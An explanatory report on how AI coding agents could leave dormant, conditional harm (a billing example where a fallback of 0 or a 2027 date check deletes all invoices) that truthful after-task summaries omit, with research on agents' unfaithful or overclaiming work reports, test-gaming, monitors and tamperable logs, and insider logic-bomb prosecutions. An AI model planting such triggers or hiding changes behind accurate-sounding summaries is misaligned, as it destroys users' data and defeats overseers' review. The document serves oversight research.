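# Dormant and conditional changes in AI agents' work that a summary does not reveal

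## What an after-task summary is made from, and what a dormant change is

A coding agent is an AI system that takes a software task in ordinary language and carries it out by reading and editing files and running commands and tests. People who hand over such work rarely follow every step. Many rely on an after-task summary, a short account of what the agent did, which the agent or another program writes when the task ends. A dormant change is a change to code or settings that has had no harmful effect by then and will have one only if a later condition is met, such as a date passing or a file disappearing. Some dormant changes are sabotage and others are mistakes. In either case, the summary may describe the change as tidying, and that description may be accurate when the summary is written.

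### What the agent leaves behind

OpenAI's *Introducing Codex* (2025) describes a typical arrangement. The agent, Codex, works on its own copy of a project in the cloud, and at launch a task took between 1 and 30 minutes. When Codex finishes, it commits its changes, saving them as a labelled step in the project's history. The user can then ask for revisions or open a pull request, a proposal to merge the changes into the shared code, which a reviewer accepts or rejects. OpenAI's engineers mostly gave Codex repetitive, well-defined jobs such as refactoring.

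Refactoring means changing the internal structure of software "without changing its observable behavior", as the software engineer Martin Fowler puts it in *Definition Of Refactoring* (2004). The definition used here is a little stricter because it requires the behaviour to stay the same for every input and state the code can meet, including states that nobody has yet observed. Agents refactor often, so it is very ordinary for a reviewer to read that an agent has tidied some code. In *Agentic Refactoring*, Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2025) examined 14,998 commits that agents had made to Java projects and found that 26.1% were explicitly intended to refactor code.

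Besides the summary, a finished task leaves a diff, test results and a change record. The diff lists the lines the agent added and removed.

The test results come from running the code. *Guidelines on Minimum Standards for Developer Verification of Software* (Black, Guttman and Okun, 2021) divides software checks into static and dynamic ones. A static check examines the code without running it, much as a human reader would, and may look for known patterns of error. A dynamic check runs the program and observes what it does. An ordinary test is a dynamic check that runs a piece of code on a chosen input and compares the output with the expected one.

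Many teams automate both kinds through continuous integration (CI). Fowler's *Continuous Integration* (2024) describes it as a practice in which every developer merges changes into the shared code at least daily, and an automated build with tests verifies each merge. According to IEEE's *Continuous integration*, the results come back within minutes. A pass therefore covers what the code did during those minutes, on that date and with the settings then in place.

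The change record is the low-level log of what the task altered: files written, commands run, settings changed and connections made. How much it covers depends on the tool. According to Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent Claude Code, the agent's checkpoints, which let a user undo its work, track edits it makes with its file-editing tools but not files it changes through shell commands. They also usually miss edits by subagents, the helper agents it starts. Other records cover more of the session. GitHub's *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs* (2026) explains that commits by its Copilot agent now carry a permanent link to the full session logs.

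The fullest records come from the operating system. King, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*, collected 4,047 agent sessions to test ways of detecting attacks. For each session, they kept the agent's transcript and a trace of its system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system to open a file, start another program or connect to a network. A session produced about 3,500 such events on average. That is too many for a person to read after a task such as tidying a billing service, so the trace has to be shortened.

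### From events to sentences

The simplest way to get a summary is to have the agent write it. Codex's instructions, which OpenAI published at launch, require it to support claims about code with a file name and line numbers, and claims about tests with the relevant terminal output. This makes the summary easier to check, but the agent still chooses what to include. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, call this risk substitution, meaning that the system that acted also explains and validates its own work.

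A second program can instead write the summary from the logs. GitHub's chatbot does a version of this, fetching an agent's session logs and answering questions about "what changed, what was validated, and why" (GitHub, *Copilot Chat now sees your agent sessions*, 2026). Session logs are already fairly readable, but system calls need translating first.

In *Tether*, Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026) built a security monitor that translates system calls into eleven kinds of named action. The monitor first works out which process started which, then tracks the files each process has read. When a process writes to a file, the monitor records a write if the process has read no other files, a copy if it has read one, and a concatenation if it has read several. For example, when an agent copies an inventory into a report, the monitor records the system calls openat, read and write as one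 action, "copy", with two file names attached. It also discards the routine reads that every program makes at start-up and groups the hundreds of calls that a directory listing can produce.

These labels are inferences. If a script reads one file and then writes unrelated text to another, the monitor still infers that data passed between them. Sistla and colleagues chose this deliberately, because it is safer for a security monitor to infer too many data flows than to miss one. A summary written from these labels can therefore report a data flow that never happened.

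The last step turns actions into prose. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) captures both the agent's exchanges with its language model and the system calls that follow. It links the two by tracing which process started which, by timing (within 100 to 500 milliseconds) and by matching details such as a file name that appears first in the model's answer and then in a system call. In one test, a hidden instruction on a web page led an agent to send a file of user accounts to an outside server. The software merged 521 events into 37, and a second language model read those and concluded that the agent's actions did not fit its stated goal. The second model could detect the mismatch because the agent had already sent the file and the events included that action.

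Grouping log entries before summarising them seems to work better than summarising them directly. *LLM4Log* (2026), a review of log analysis with language models, reports that the most effective systems do not summarise raw logs directly. Summaries still lose information, however. Shi and DiFranzo use the word "compression" for the case in which a brief result stands for many steps and hides the decisive one. *Bridging the Gap on AI-Assisted Scientific Software Development Through Transparency and Traceability* (2026) describes a case from scientific programming in which AI-written summaries of session logs "abbreviated or obscured the agent's actual decision-making". The paper doesn't count how often this happened, but suggests explicitly telling the agent to preserve its critical decisions.

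Most descriptions of agents' work match the code. Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, scored 23,247 pull requests by five agents and found that 1.7% had descriptions highly inconsistent with the changes. The rate for refactoring was 3.5%, and the most common fault there was understating the scope of the change. These figures are rough, because the score caught only 55% of the misaligned descriptions in a hand-labelled sample. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026), which compares agents' pull requests with human ones, also reports consistently high similarity between agents' descriptions and their diffs.

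Both studies measure how well a description matches the code change. Gong and colleagues' score, for example, combines the description's length relative to the amount of code changed, the file types it mentions and the type of task. A description could score well on all of these even if the changed code was set to stay inactive until a certain date.

### Triggers, payloads and logic bombs

The terms for dormant code come from computer security. The trigger is the condition that must hold before the dormant effect can occur, and the payload is the code or action that runs when that condition is met. A logic bomb is a payload that somebody has deliberately planted behind a trigger. The *logic bomb* entry in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) also specifies that the code is "intentionally inserted". A logic bomb triggered by a date or a delay is usually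 called a time bomb. TechTarget's *logic bomb* article gives the deletion of a particular employee's record as another classic trigger, and notes that the range of possible conditions is virtually unlimited.

"Dormant change" is a broader term than "logic bomb" because it doesn't require intent. A programmer may carelessly choose a default value that sits unused for a year and then does the same damage as a logic bomb. Anyone trying to find the change before it takes effect faces largely the same problem in both cases.

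King and colleagues' results suggest how hard dormant items are to detect. They use "dormant" more narrowly, for sessions in which the agent's environment contained a planted attack that the session never exercised. Their measure of a detector was, in effect, the chance that it ranks an attacked session above a harmless one. When they added sessions in which the agent had used the planted item without visible effect, that chance barely changed. When they also counted the dormant sessions as attacks, it fell by 0.08 to 0.18, depending on the detector and the evidence it used. The planted items came from an outside attacker rather than the agent's own edits, but the same difficulty applies, because a detector that relies on what happened has little evidence when the payload has not run.

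### The billing example

Suppose a company's billing service keeps invoices for seven years, and a nightly job deletes older ones. The seven-year limit is a named constant in the code. Someone asks an agent to tidy the service, and the agent moves the limit into a settings file, where staff can change it without editing code.

```
# before
function retention_days():
    return RETENTION_DAYS          # constant: 2555, seven years

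# after
function retention_days():
    if settings_file exists:
        return settings_file.invoice_retention_days    # 2555
    return 0

# the nightly job, which the agent does not touch
for each invoice:
    if age_in_days(invoice) >= retention_days():
        delete(invoice)
```

On the day of the task, the settings file exists and contains 2555, so the nightly job deletes the same invoices as before. All 212 tests pass. Months later, a routine migration moves the company's settings to a new system and removes the old file. That night the function returns 0, and because every invoice is at least zero days old, the job deletes all of them.

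The trigger is the missing file, and the payload is the deletion loop. The loop was already in the service before the agent's change, so a reviewer who searched the agent's diff for the word "delete" would find nothing. The zero may be an honest mistake, since a programmer could easily take it to mean "no limit", but if the agent chose it to destroy the invoices, the line is a logic bomb.

In the second version the trigger is a date. The task takes place in 2026, and the new function reads:

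```
function retention_days():
    if current_year() >= 2027:
        return 0
    return settings_file.invoice_retention_days        # 2555
```

Here a missing settings file only stops the job with an error. The invoices disappear on the first night of 2027, even though the settings file is in place and nobody has changed anything since the task.

On the day of the task, a fair reader of the change record might write this about either version:

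> I tidied the billing service and moved the invoice retention period (seven years) from a constant in the code to the settings file. The current value is unchanged. All 212 tests pass.

Each sentence is true that day. The system calls behind the two versions would also look almost identical. In both, the agent read some code, wrote to two files and started the test suite, which finished without an error. A trace like the one King and colleagues collected contains commands and file paths, and an edited file has the same path whatever the new lines do.

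The diff contains the new lines, and in an example this short the bare year looks odd. The zero is easier to miss, especially among dozens of harmless edits. Jarmak (2026) opens *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* with a similar scene, in which the tests have passed and a reviewer is looking at a compact diff, and points out that the available record may not establish whether the tests exercised the relevant behaviour. In the billing service they did not, because none of the 212 tests removes the settings file or moves the clock forward.

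Common minimum standards would not have required such a test. Black and colleagues ask for tests that cover at least 80% of the code, and in all but the smallest services, a single "return 0" could easily be in the untested part. They also exclude configuration files, and the number that keeps the invoices safe is now in one.

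## How a true summary can leave out the harm

Every sentence in the summary of the billing task was true, but the change it described would later destroy every invoice.

1. An after-task summary reports events, meaning things that happened before somebody or something wrote it.
2. The harm from a dormant change is not one of those events, because its trigger has not yet held.
3. A summary can therefore report every event of the task correctly and contain nothing about the harm.

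### Events and conditional effects

The first premise describes how people and programs usually write summaries. System calls, terminal output and test results record what has already happened. A diff, however, contains instructions, which can apply to a situation that has never arisen. A summary still usually describes the diff as events, such as the agent moving a limit or adding a default.

On the day of the task, it was already true that the nightly job would delete every invoice if the settings file disappeared. This is a conditional effect, meaning what a change would do under stated conditions, whether or not they have occurred. Code has its conditional effects from the moment the agent saves it, just as a wine glass is fragile even if it has never broken. A summary could state these effects, so a true summary need not leave out the harm. It probably will, though, unless its writer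 works out what the code would do in circumstances that nobody has yet observed.

The second premise also needs some care, because although the deletion lies in the future, the agent wrote the line "return 0" during the task. Writing it was an event that a detailed enough summary would mention. But even a summary that repeated the whole diff would leave out the harm, which also depends on a deletion loop that the agent never touched and on a migration months away.

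### Three sentences about the billing service

A summary of the billing task might contain any of these sentences:

- "I moved the retention period to the settings file."
- "All 212 tests pass."
- "The service's behaviour is unchanged."

The change record supports the sentence about the move. It shows that the agent wrote to both files, and the diff shows the number removed from one and added to the other. The sentence about the tests describes what happened in a single run.

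Agents sometimes misreport even simple observations. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, describe an agent that kept only one line of a code checker's output, which showed that the tool had checked 236 files and applied no fixes. The agent then reported "All clean," but a later check found a formatting error. The agent had treated evidence that the tool ran as evidence that the files had no errors.

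The sentence about behaviour is a much broader claim than the other two. It is true only if the old and new versions of the function return the same value in every state the service can run in, where a state includes the date and the contents of the disk. The tests check only the new version, in the few states they set up. When the settings file is missing, the old version returns 2555 and the new version returns 0. The sentence is therefore false on the day the agent writes it, although nothing has gone wrong yet.

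A log of events cannot support a claim about every state; only an argument about the code itself, such as a proof, could. *Test-Driven Approaches to Software Engineering with Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, makes the same distinction for refactoring. One discrepancy between the original and the new program refutes equivalence for that case, but a finite run without a discrepancy has "a weaker meaning". The survey recommends describing passing tests only as evidence of the tested behaviour.

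In practice, agents often claim more than their work supports. Yang and colleagues analysed 339 claims that a user had challenged and the agent had then admitted were wrong or unsupported. In 71 of them (20.9%), the agent had promised behaviour under a condition that its code did not handle. In an overlapping group of 56 (16.5%), it had treated a real edit or a limited check as proof of some further effect. One agent had to give newly created, rebuilt and recovered database tables the same indexes. Two tests passed, and the agent announced "All tasks complete." But for tables whose key already combined several columns, the code exited before the step that ensures the indexes exist. Users noticed all of these errors, so the collection probably underrepresents promises about conditions that never arose while the user was watching.

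Yang and colleagues suggest that a report should name the conditions under which the agent checked a claim and list what the agent has not checked. For the billing service, that might read: "All 212 tests pass with the settings file in place. I have not run the nightly job without it." This is hardly longer than the original and identifies the trigger, but the agent can write it only if it thinks of the possibility that the file is missing.

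### Truth, completeness and honesty

A summary can contain only true sentences and still be incomplete, and it can be more complete on one subject than another. The billing summary covers most of what the agent did but entirely leaves out what the code would do without its settings file. The writer's honesty depends on whether it is trying to make the reader believe something it does not believe itself.

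The writer of the summary may not know what happens when the settings file is missing. A program that works from system calls cannot determine this, and an agent may have typed the zero without considering its effect. In these cases the summary is both true and honest, so making the writer more honest would not change it.

Now suppose the agent chose the zero in order to destroy the invoices and does not mention that intent. It can submit exactly the same summary. Every sentence is still true, but the summary is dishonest, and a reader who has only the text cannot tell whether the agent meant to destroy the invoices.

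Agents have omitted information from their reports that was in their own records. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked agents to review sets of files and report how they had scoped the review, in 1,140 runs across 12 models. In 774 runs, the agent saw none of the distinctive lines in at least one file. It falsely claimed a complete review in 409 of these, did not mention the gap in 213 and admitted it in 152. Smyth and colleagues make no inference about intent, but each agent's transcript listed the files it had opened. *AgentSWE* (2026), a test in which agents build other agents, describes a final report that omitted four regressions the model had recorded for the version it delivered.

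NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes a contrasting case, in which the company's security testers got a coding agent to make an unrequested change and leave it out of the summary. The omitted change was in the diff.

An agent could also mention the condition in words that sound routine, such as "The function falls back to 0 if the settings file is missing." This sentence is true and includes the trigger. But programmers often add fallback values, so the sentence will worry only a reader who remembers that the nightly job compares each invoice's age with this number. Whether the sentence is honest depends on what the agent expects the reader to conclude from it.

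One way to learn what an agent intends is to ask before it acts. In *EPISTEME*, Bobadilla, Cesarano and colleagues (2026) built a harness, the program that carries out an agent's commands, that requires the agent to give a reason for each action. For shell commands, the agent must also declare the type of action. The harness then records what actually changed in a journal that the agent cannot edit. They tested it with two openly available models on programming tasks whose tests contradict the specification, so that an agent can pass only by cheating. The agents cheated in 49 of 400 completed runs and disclosed it in their stated reasons in 44 of those. In three of the other five, the agent changed a test and gave a reason that only described a problem, such as "The test expecting 0 is incorrect," much like the routine-sounding sentence about the fallback.

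The automatic part of the check did much less. The harness found a contradiction between declaration and effect in only three runs, and the agents had disclosed the cheating in all three anyway. It could not find one in any of the 33 runs in which an agent tailored its code to the faulty test, because those agents used file-editing tools, and the harness labels every such edit as a lasting change without requiring a declaration. It would also correctly label the edit to the billing function as a lasting change and find no mismatch.

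### How accurate AI-written descriptions are

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 measure how well AI-written descriptions match the work they describe. The results range from reassuring to rather poor, depending mostly on how strictly the researchers judged the match.

The reassuring figures come from automatic scores. Gong and colleagues found that 1.7% of pull requests overall were highly inconsistent, but the rate ranged from 0.4% for Devin to 8.7% for GitHub Copilot. They also sorted 432 partly or wholly misaligned descriptions by hand. The most common fault, at 45.4%, was claiming a change that the code did not contain, and another 22.0% left out significant changes. Projects accepted 28.3% of the highly inconsistent pull requests and 80.0% of the rest. Reviewers may not have caught the mismatch, because some of the inconsistent pull requests may have been unfinished. Gong and colleagues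 advise reviewers to watch for empty diffs and work-in-progress markers.

Two studies compare how well agents and humans describe their code changes. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* covers 24,014 merged pull requests by agents and 5,081 by humans. It uses language models to turn each description and diff into lists of numbers, which are closer together when the texts have similar meanings. With one of these models, the average similarity was 0.936 for agents and 0.929 for humans, out of a maximum of 1. Pham and Ghaleb (2026), in *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment*, sampled 647 agent and 571 human pull requests. Agents described single commits better (a median of 0.72 against 0.68) but whole pull requests slightly worse (0.86 against 0.88).

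Similarity of meaning is a weak test of truth, since a description can cover the right topic and still be false. Liu, Lin and Thongtanunam (2025), in *Hallucinations in Code Change to Natural Language Generation*, looked for invented or unsupported content in machine-written text about code changes. Pham and Ghaleb cite that study's hallucination rates as 20% for commit messages and 50% for review comments.

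Yang and colleagues applied the strictest standard and found the worst result. They took 435 work reports from real sessions, one per session, and checked each claim against the conversation and tool records that preceded it. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports (37.24%), and three or more in 57. The gap between this rate and Gong and colleagues' 1.7% is smaller than it looks, because Gong and colleagues count a description only when its overall score is low, while Yang and colleagues count any report with a single unsupported sentence. The sessions Yang and colleagues studied came from developers who had agreed to publish their logs, so the rate may differ inside companies.

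Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, studied 20,574 real sessions and found that problems serious enough for developers to object to became less frequent overall, while inaccurate self-reports made up a growing share of them. Inaccurate reports also tend to overstate completion. In *AgentSWE*, the records contradicted nine final reports, all of which claimed completion, and none of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure.

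Software can check quite well whether claims are faithful to the record. Yang and colleagues built a detector on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra that compares each claim with the session's records. It found 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of its alarms were correct. Without the detector, the same model found 60% when asked to find unfaithful claims. The detector succeeds when the records contradict a claim or clearly show less than was claimed.

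The billing summary would probably score well even on the strictest of these measures, since everything it reports did happen. Yang and colleagues' rules state that a missing test is not enough to make a claim unfaithful. If the agent had added "behaviour is unchanged", a strict reader could have objected that the records did not establish it. Deleting that sentence would make the summary more faithful but tell the reader nothing more about the missing file. Yang and colleagues also point out that rewarding agents in training only for avoiding false claims would encourage them to leave things out.

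### Objections to the argument

A summary can leave out a harm that a careful reader would find in the diff. In the billing example, the condition is visible in the new function, which is only five lines long, and the reader needs only to ask what returning 0 would do.

However, many changes have no such reader. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by AI agents in fairly popular GitHub projects and found that 61.38% had no review. Among those with a review, only AI systems had commented on 58.77%, only humans on 10.14%, and both on the rest. A human therefore took part in reviewing about 16% of all the pull requests, and that count includes comments as slight as "lgtm" (looks good to me). The lack of review is partly normal for open-source projects. In projects that also had human-written pull requests in the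 data, agents' pull requests went unreviewed slightly less often than people's (28.92% against 34.52%). Some developers presumably also read an agent's diff without leaving a comment.

*Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners, and 61.1% said they required more evidence for AI-written pull requests than for human ones. When an AI had written the code, 55.2% counted their own reasoning through critical cases as sufficient evidence, compared with 28.5% when a person had. Reasoning through cases is the right way to find a dormant change, provided the reviewer thinks of the case where the settings file is missing. The reviewer must also open the nightly job, which is outside the diff, to learn what the number controls. But in an experiment that Bobadilla and colleagues cite, 94% of human developers failed to detect sabotage by a coding agent.

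The objection is right only that the diff contains information the summary lacks. A summary that makes the change sound like tidying may still discourage people from reading the diff, which is a practical problem even when the code is available to them.

A summary would be safer if it were built from records that the operating system captures and the agent cannot falsify, but most current records are not of this kind. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record an outsider can check without trusting the software that wrote it. A digital seal does not help much, because it shows only that nobody has altered the record since its creation. When Dai and colleagues made one harness write false records in 28 runs, the seal passed verification every time.

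Records can also be wrong without any tampering. SWE-agent, a widely used research harness, rejects some of the model's replies and saves neither the reply nor the rejection. This happened in 19 of its 28 runs with one company's model, and nothing in the saved records showed the gap.

An independent record fixes most of this. Dai and colleagues' sandbox kept its own ledger of what passed between the harness and the model and of which programs ran. Comparing the records with this ledger exposed 109 of 115 deliberate alterations in one set. In another set, for which they had fixed the rules in advance, it exposed 64 of 66 and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records. Among AI readers that lacked the ledger and did not suspect a large share of clean records, the best noticed about half of the alterations.

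The objection is largely right about events, and a company that wants to rely on summaries should keep such a ledger. The ledger lets a reader trust that the agent moved the retention period and ran the tests. But even a perfect ledger of the billing task would not include the deletion, which had not happened yet.

The most ambitious reply is that the summary hardly matters because a capable AI reviewer will read the entire change. Monperrus (2026) takes roughly this position in *The End of Code Review*. He argues that mandatory human review gives little assurance because human reviewers approve agents' code when it looks right and the tests pass. An independent agent can consider the full files, the test suite and the project's history together. He would keep human approval for high-risk changes and let agents approve most others, explicitly including refactoring.

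This argument has merit, because a reviewer that can see the whole billing service can connect the zero with the deletion loop, a step that a person reading only the diff is likely to miss. Monperrus concedes that an AI reviewer may silently approve a defect, and that a reviewer from the same model family as the author may share its blind spots. If the agent that wrote the zero took it to mean "no limit", a closely related reviewer might read it the same way. He proposes using several different models and training reviewers to admit uncertainty. This report later discusses how often AI reviewers catch such changes.

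The text accompanying code can also influence an AI reviewer. In *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) kept the code fixed and changed only the accompanying text, such as who had written the code or what an earlier check had concluded. This shifted the security verdicts of all eight models they tested. Some review tools give the model the pull request's title and description along with the diff, so a reassuring summary may affect the reviewer that was meant to remove the need to rely on it.

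An AI reviewer also cannot tell from the code what state the system will later be in. It can work out that a missing settings file leads to deletion, but not that the company will migrate its settings in the spring. It has to judge which of many possible conditions are worth reporting, and then somebody has to read the report. For the billing service, the useful report is one sentence: "If the settings file disappears, the nightly job will delete every invoice."

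## Logic bombs planted by insiders, and how they were found

Employees planted conditional code in their employers' systems long before AI agents existed, and prosecutors have taken some of them to court. The court records show which triggers they chose, how long the code lay dormant and how it was found. Researchers at CERT, a computer security centre at Carnegie Mellon University, have catalogued a broader set of attacks by insiders, meaning current or former employees and contractors who misuse their access.

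### Kinds of trigger

The most common trigger in these records is a date. The code checks the system clock and runs the payload once a stored date arrives. Some date triggers run on a repeating schedule. *Insider Threat Study* (Keeney, Kowalski and colleagues, 2005) describes a network administrator who planted a time bomb just before he resigned. Several days later it deleted every file on three servers, and an outside consultant needed five days to help restore them. Two days after that, the files disappeared again. After this second deletion, the consultants finally found a script scheduled to run at 3 a.m. every Wednesday.

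A count or a delay can also trigger a logic bomb. *Programming Techniques Used as an Insider Attack Tool* (Cappelli, Caron and colleagues, 2008) describes a contractor who altered a script that archives log files when they reach a certain volume, so that at that volume it would delete all the organisation's files. The timing depended on how busy the system was, so a reviewer looking for a suspicious date would not have found one. In another case, a programmer added two lines to his employer's main product, a communications interface. Months after he left, the product began inserting the letter "i" at random into the data it transmitted. The CERT accounts differ on the delay, which Cappelli and colleagues put at five months and Keeney and colleagues at more than six.

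Other triggers depend on the state of an account rather than the time, for example whether a particular employee can still log in. Such a condition may be met at any point, or never.

A logic bomb can also run its payload when a regular event, such as a weekly login, fails to occur. Engineers call this a dead man's switch. None of the CERT case summaries or the prosecutions described below contains a clear example, but the first version of the billing change is similar, because it does harm when a file that has always been there is missing. A tester has to take something away from the system to find a trigger like this.

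The trigger may even be ordinary use of the software. Cappelli and colleagues describe an IT manager at a state agency who disabled a single line of code that notified the security office whenever anyone used a certain function. The change had no effect until he used the function himself, and he then committed fraud for more than two years without being detected. He had only removed a safeguard, so there was no destructive code to find.

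### Davis Lu and the account check

Davis Lu was a software developer at a company in Beachwood, Ohio, from November 2007 to October 2019. The Hacker News, citing a local news site, names the company as Eaton, which makes power management equipment. The Justice Department's official account is *Chinese National Who Deployed "Kill Switch" Code on Employer's Network Sentenced*, from August 2025.

In 2018 a reorganisation reduced Lu's responsibilities and system access, and he began to sabotage his employer's systems. By 4 August 2019 he had introduced code that crashed servers and stopped people from logging in. Some of it repeatedly started new threads (tasks that a program runs in parallel) without ending the old ones, until the server hung or crashed. He also deleted coworkers' profile files.

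Lu's kill switch, by contrast, lay dormant. It checked whether his credentials were still enabled in Active Directory, where the company kept its user accounts, and would lock out every user if they were not. Lu named the code "IsDLEnabledinAD", short for "Is Davis Lu enabled in Active Directory".

On 9 September 2019 the company put Lu on leave and told him to hand in his laptop. The kill switch activated automatically and locked out thousands of users around the world. Lu deleted encrypted data the same day. Investigators later found that he had searched online for ways to gain higher privileges, hide processes and delete files quickly. The company lost hundreds of thousands of dollars. A jury convicted Lu in March 2025 of intentionally damaging protected computers, and in August a judge sentenced him to four years in prison and three years of supervised release.

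While Lu's account was enabled, the check did not activate the lockout, so ordinary testing would not have revealed it. The company triggered the lockout by disabling the account, which was a sensible precaution. Keeney and colleagues advise employers to disable a departing employee's accounts immediately, because many insiders in their cases attacked through accounts that were still open.

The code's name was a strong clue for anyone who read it, since a company's login system has no obvious reason to depend on one developer's account. In describing the case, the Justice Department does not mention whether anyone reviewed the code before it went live. A summary could truthfully have called the code a check against the user directory.

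### Five bombs set for a date

Timothy Lloyd was the only system administrator at Omega Engineering, a New Jersey manufacturer of industrial measuring instruments. *United States of America v. Timothy Lloyd* (2001), a ruling by the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit, describes the evidence at his trial. According to government witnesses, in late June 1996 he introduced a policy to "clean up" the computers in the manufacturing department. Employees had to save their files to the central server and could not make their own backups. A colleague objected that removing programs from individual computers could bring down the whole system.

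Omega fired Lloyd on 10 July. On 31 July the server would not start, and about 1,200 programs, including those that ran the company's machines, were gone. According to Computerworld's *Jury Convicts Net Manager in Landmark Case* (2000), the first worker to arrive that morning set off the deletion by logging on. A government expert testified that the code would run when anyone logged on after 30 July, so the trigger combined a date with an ordinary event. He also testified that Lloyd had planted it before 21 February and tested it on that day, 21 April and 30 May. The tests worked, but Lloyd restored the data each time, and according to the Justice Department the company noticed nothing.

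Lloyd's lawyers argued that the deletion could have been an accident or the work of another employee. They pointed out that other people had top-level access and that two former employees' computers had kept working because those employees had made their own backups. The expert ruled out an accident because the commands were so specific, and he had found the same commands on a hard drive from Lloyd's home. The jury convicted Lloyd after 12 hours of deliberation. The trial judge ordered a new trial because a juror had seen a news report about a computer virus, but the government appealed and the conviction stood. The damage exceeded $10 million. Computerworld's *Computer saboteur sentenced to federal prison* reports a sentence of 41 months and more than $2 million in restitution.

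Roger Duronio, a system administrator at the brokerage UBS PaineWebber, expected a $50,000 bonus and received $32,500. According to the Justice Department's *Disgruntled UBS PaineWebber Employee Charged with Allegedly Unleashing "Logic Bomb"* (2002), he built a logic bomb between about November 2001 and February 2002. He resigned on 22 February. The code began deleting files on more than 1,000 computers in branch offices at 9:30 a.m. on 4 March. Duronio had also spent over $21,000 on put options (contracts that gain value when a share price falls) that expired on 15 March. The share price held steady and he lost the money.

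The damage and repairs cost the company more than $3 million. The Justice Department's *Former UBS Computer Systems Manager Gets 97 Months for Unleashing "Logic Bomb"* (2006) reports that he was sentenced to 97 months in prison and ordered to pay $3.1 million in restitution. Cappelli and colleagues describe what is almost certainly the same case, without naming him. They add that he spread the code through the company's standard software distribution methods. A record of what he did might therefore have looked like a routine update.

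Yung-Hsun Lin was a system administrator at Medco Health Solutions, which managed prescription benefits. According to the indictment, the Justice Department's *United States of America v. Yung-Hsun Lin* (2006), he altered existing scripts on about 3 October 2003, when he feared being laid off. The code was meant to wipe about 70 servers on 23 April 2004, his birthday. His targets included a database that pharmacists used to check for dangerous drug interactions. Medco laid off four administrators on 6 October 2003 but kept Lin. He left the code in place and edited its trigger a month later.

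The trigger condition was met on his birthday, but an error in the code stopped it from deleting anything. Lin corrected the error in September 2004 and set the code to run on his next birthday. On 1 January 2005, another administrator who was investigating a system error found the code inside other scripts, and Medco's security staff disabled it. Lin pleaded guilty and was sentenced to 30 months in prison and ordered to pay $81,200 in restitution, according to the Justice Department's *Former Systems Administrator Gets 30 Months in Prison for Planting "Logic Bomb"* (2008).

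The mortgage company Fannie Mae dismissed Rajendrasinh Makwana, a contractor who worked on its servers, on 24 October 2008. According to Raw Story (2010), it did so because an earlier piece of faulty code had changed server settings without authorisation. Makwana finished the day at his desk, and his administrative access stayed open until the evening. That afternoon he wrote a script intended to destroy all the data on the company's network of almost 5,000 servers on 31 January 2009. A senior engineer found it inside a routine program on 29 October. A judge sentenced Makwana to 41 months in prison, according to the Justice Department's *Fannie Mae Computer Intruder Sentenced to Over 3 Years in Prison* (2010).

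David Tinley, a contractor for Siemens in Pennsylvania, planted logic bombs in programs he had designed because he wanted repeat business. According to the Justice Department's *Siemens Contract Employee Gets Jail Time for Intentionally Damaging Computers* (2019), he did this from about 2014 to May 2016, and the bombs made the programs malfunction after a certain date. Siemens did not know the cause and had him fix them. Infosecurity Magazine's *Siemens Contractor Jailed for Planting Logic Bombs* (2019) identifies the programs as spreadsheets for managing orders. The scheme came to light when a malfunction occurred while Tinley was out of town and he gave Siemens staff the password. He was sentenced to six months in prison, fined $7,500, and paid $42,000 in restitution.

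The table compares the six cases. The summaries are invented, but each could have been true on the day of the change. The last column is a judgement about which check would have worked, since none of the official accounts mentions anyone running one beforehand.

| Case | What the trigger read | How long the code lay dormant | A possible true summary | Found before or after it fired | Dynamic check that would have exposed it |
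|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lu | Whether his own account was enabled | At least five weeks, if in place by 4 August | "Added a check against the user directory." | After | Log in to a copy of the system with Lu's account disabled |
| Lloyd (Omega) | The date, when someone logged on | More than five months | "Added a program to the file server." | After | Log on to a copy of the server with its clock set to August 1996 |
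| Duronio (UBS PaineWebber) | The date and probably the time | Up to about four months | "Sent an updated script to the branch computers." | After | Run a copy of a branch computer through the coming months, including office hours |
| Lin (Medco) | The date | 15 months until discovery, including one failed firing | "Edited several existing server scripts." | After the failed firing, before any harm | Run the scripts on a copy with the clock set to 23 April, and look for errors as well as deletions |
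| Makwana (Fannie Mae) | The date | Five days until discovery, 94 days before it was due | "Updated a routine program." | Before | Run the program on a copy with the clock set to 31 January 2009 |
| Tinley (Siemens) | The date | Unclear; he planted bombs over about two years | "Updated the order spreadsheet." | After several malfunctions | Open a copy of the spreadsheet with the clock set ahead |

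Changing the system clock would have set off the code in five of the six cases, though at Omega someone would also have had to log on to the server. It would not have set off Lu's code, which depended on an account being disabled.

A test that moved the clock forward could also have missed Lin's logic bomb. If a tester had set the clock to his birthday in 2004, the payload would have started and then failed, leaving the data intact. A tester who checked only whether files had survived would have passed the code. Lin repaired it five months later, so it would have needed a new test.

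### What the CERT studies found

Keeney and colleagues studied 49 cases of insider sabotage from 1996 to 2002, most of which did not involve logic bombs. A specific event or series of events prompted the insider in 92% of cases, most often dismissal (47%). By the time of the incident, 59% of the insiders had left their jobs. 62% planned ahead, and in 27% of cases the preparations included technical steps such as building and testing a logic bomb.

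Employers gave 57% of the insiders system administrator access when they hired them, but only 43% of all the insiders still had authorised access at the time of the attack. Someone who expects to lose access has a reason to plant a logic bomb, since the code can run after they leave.

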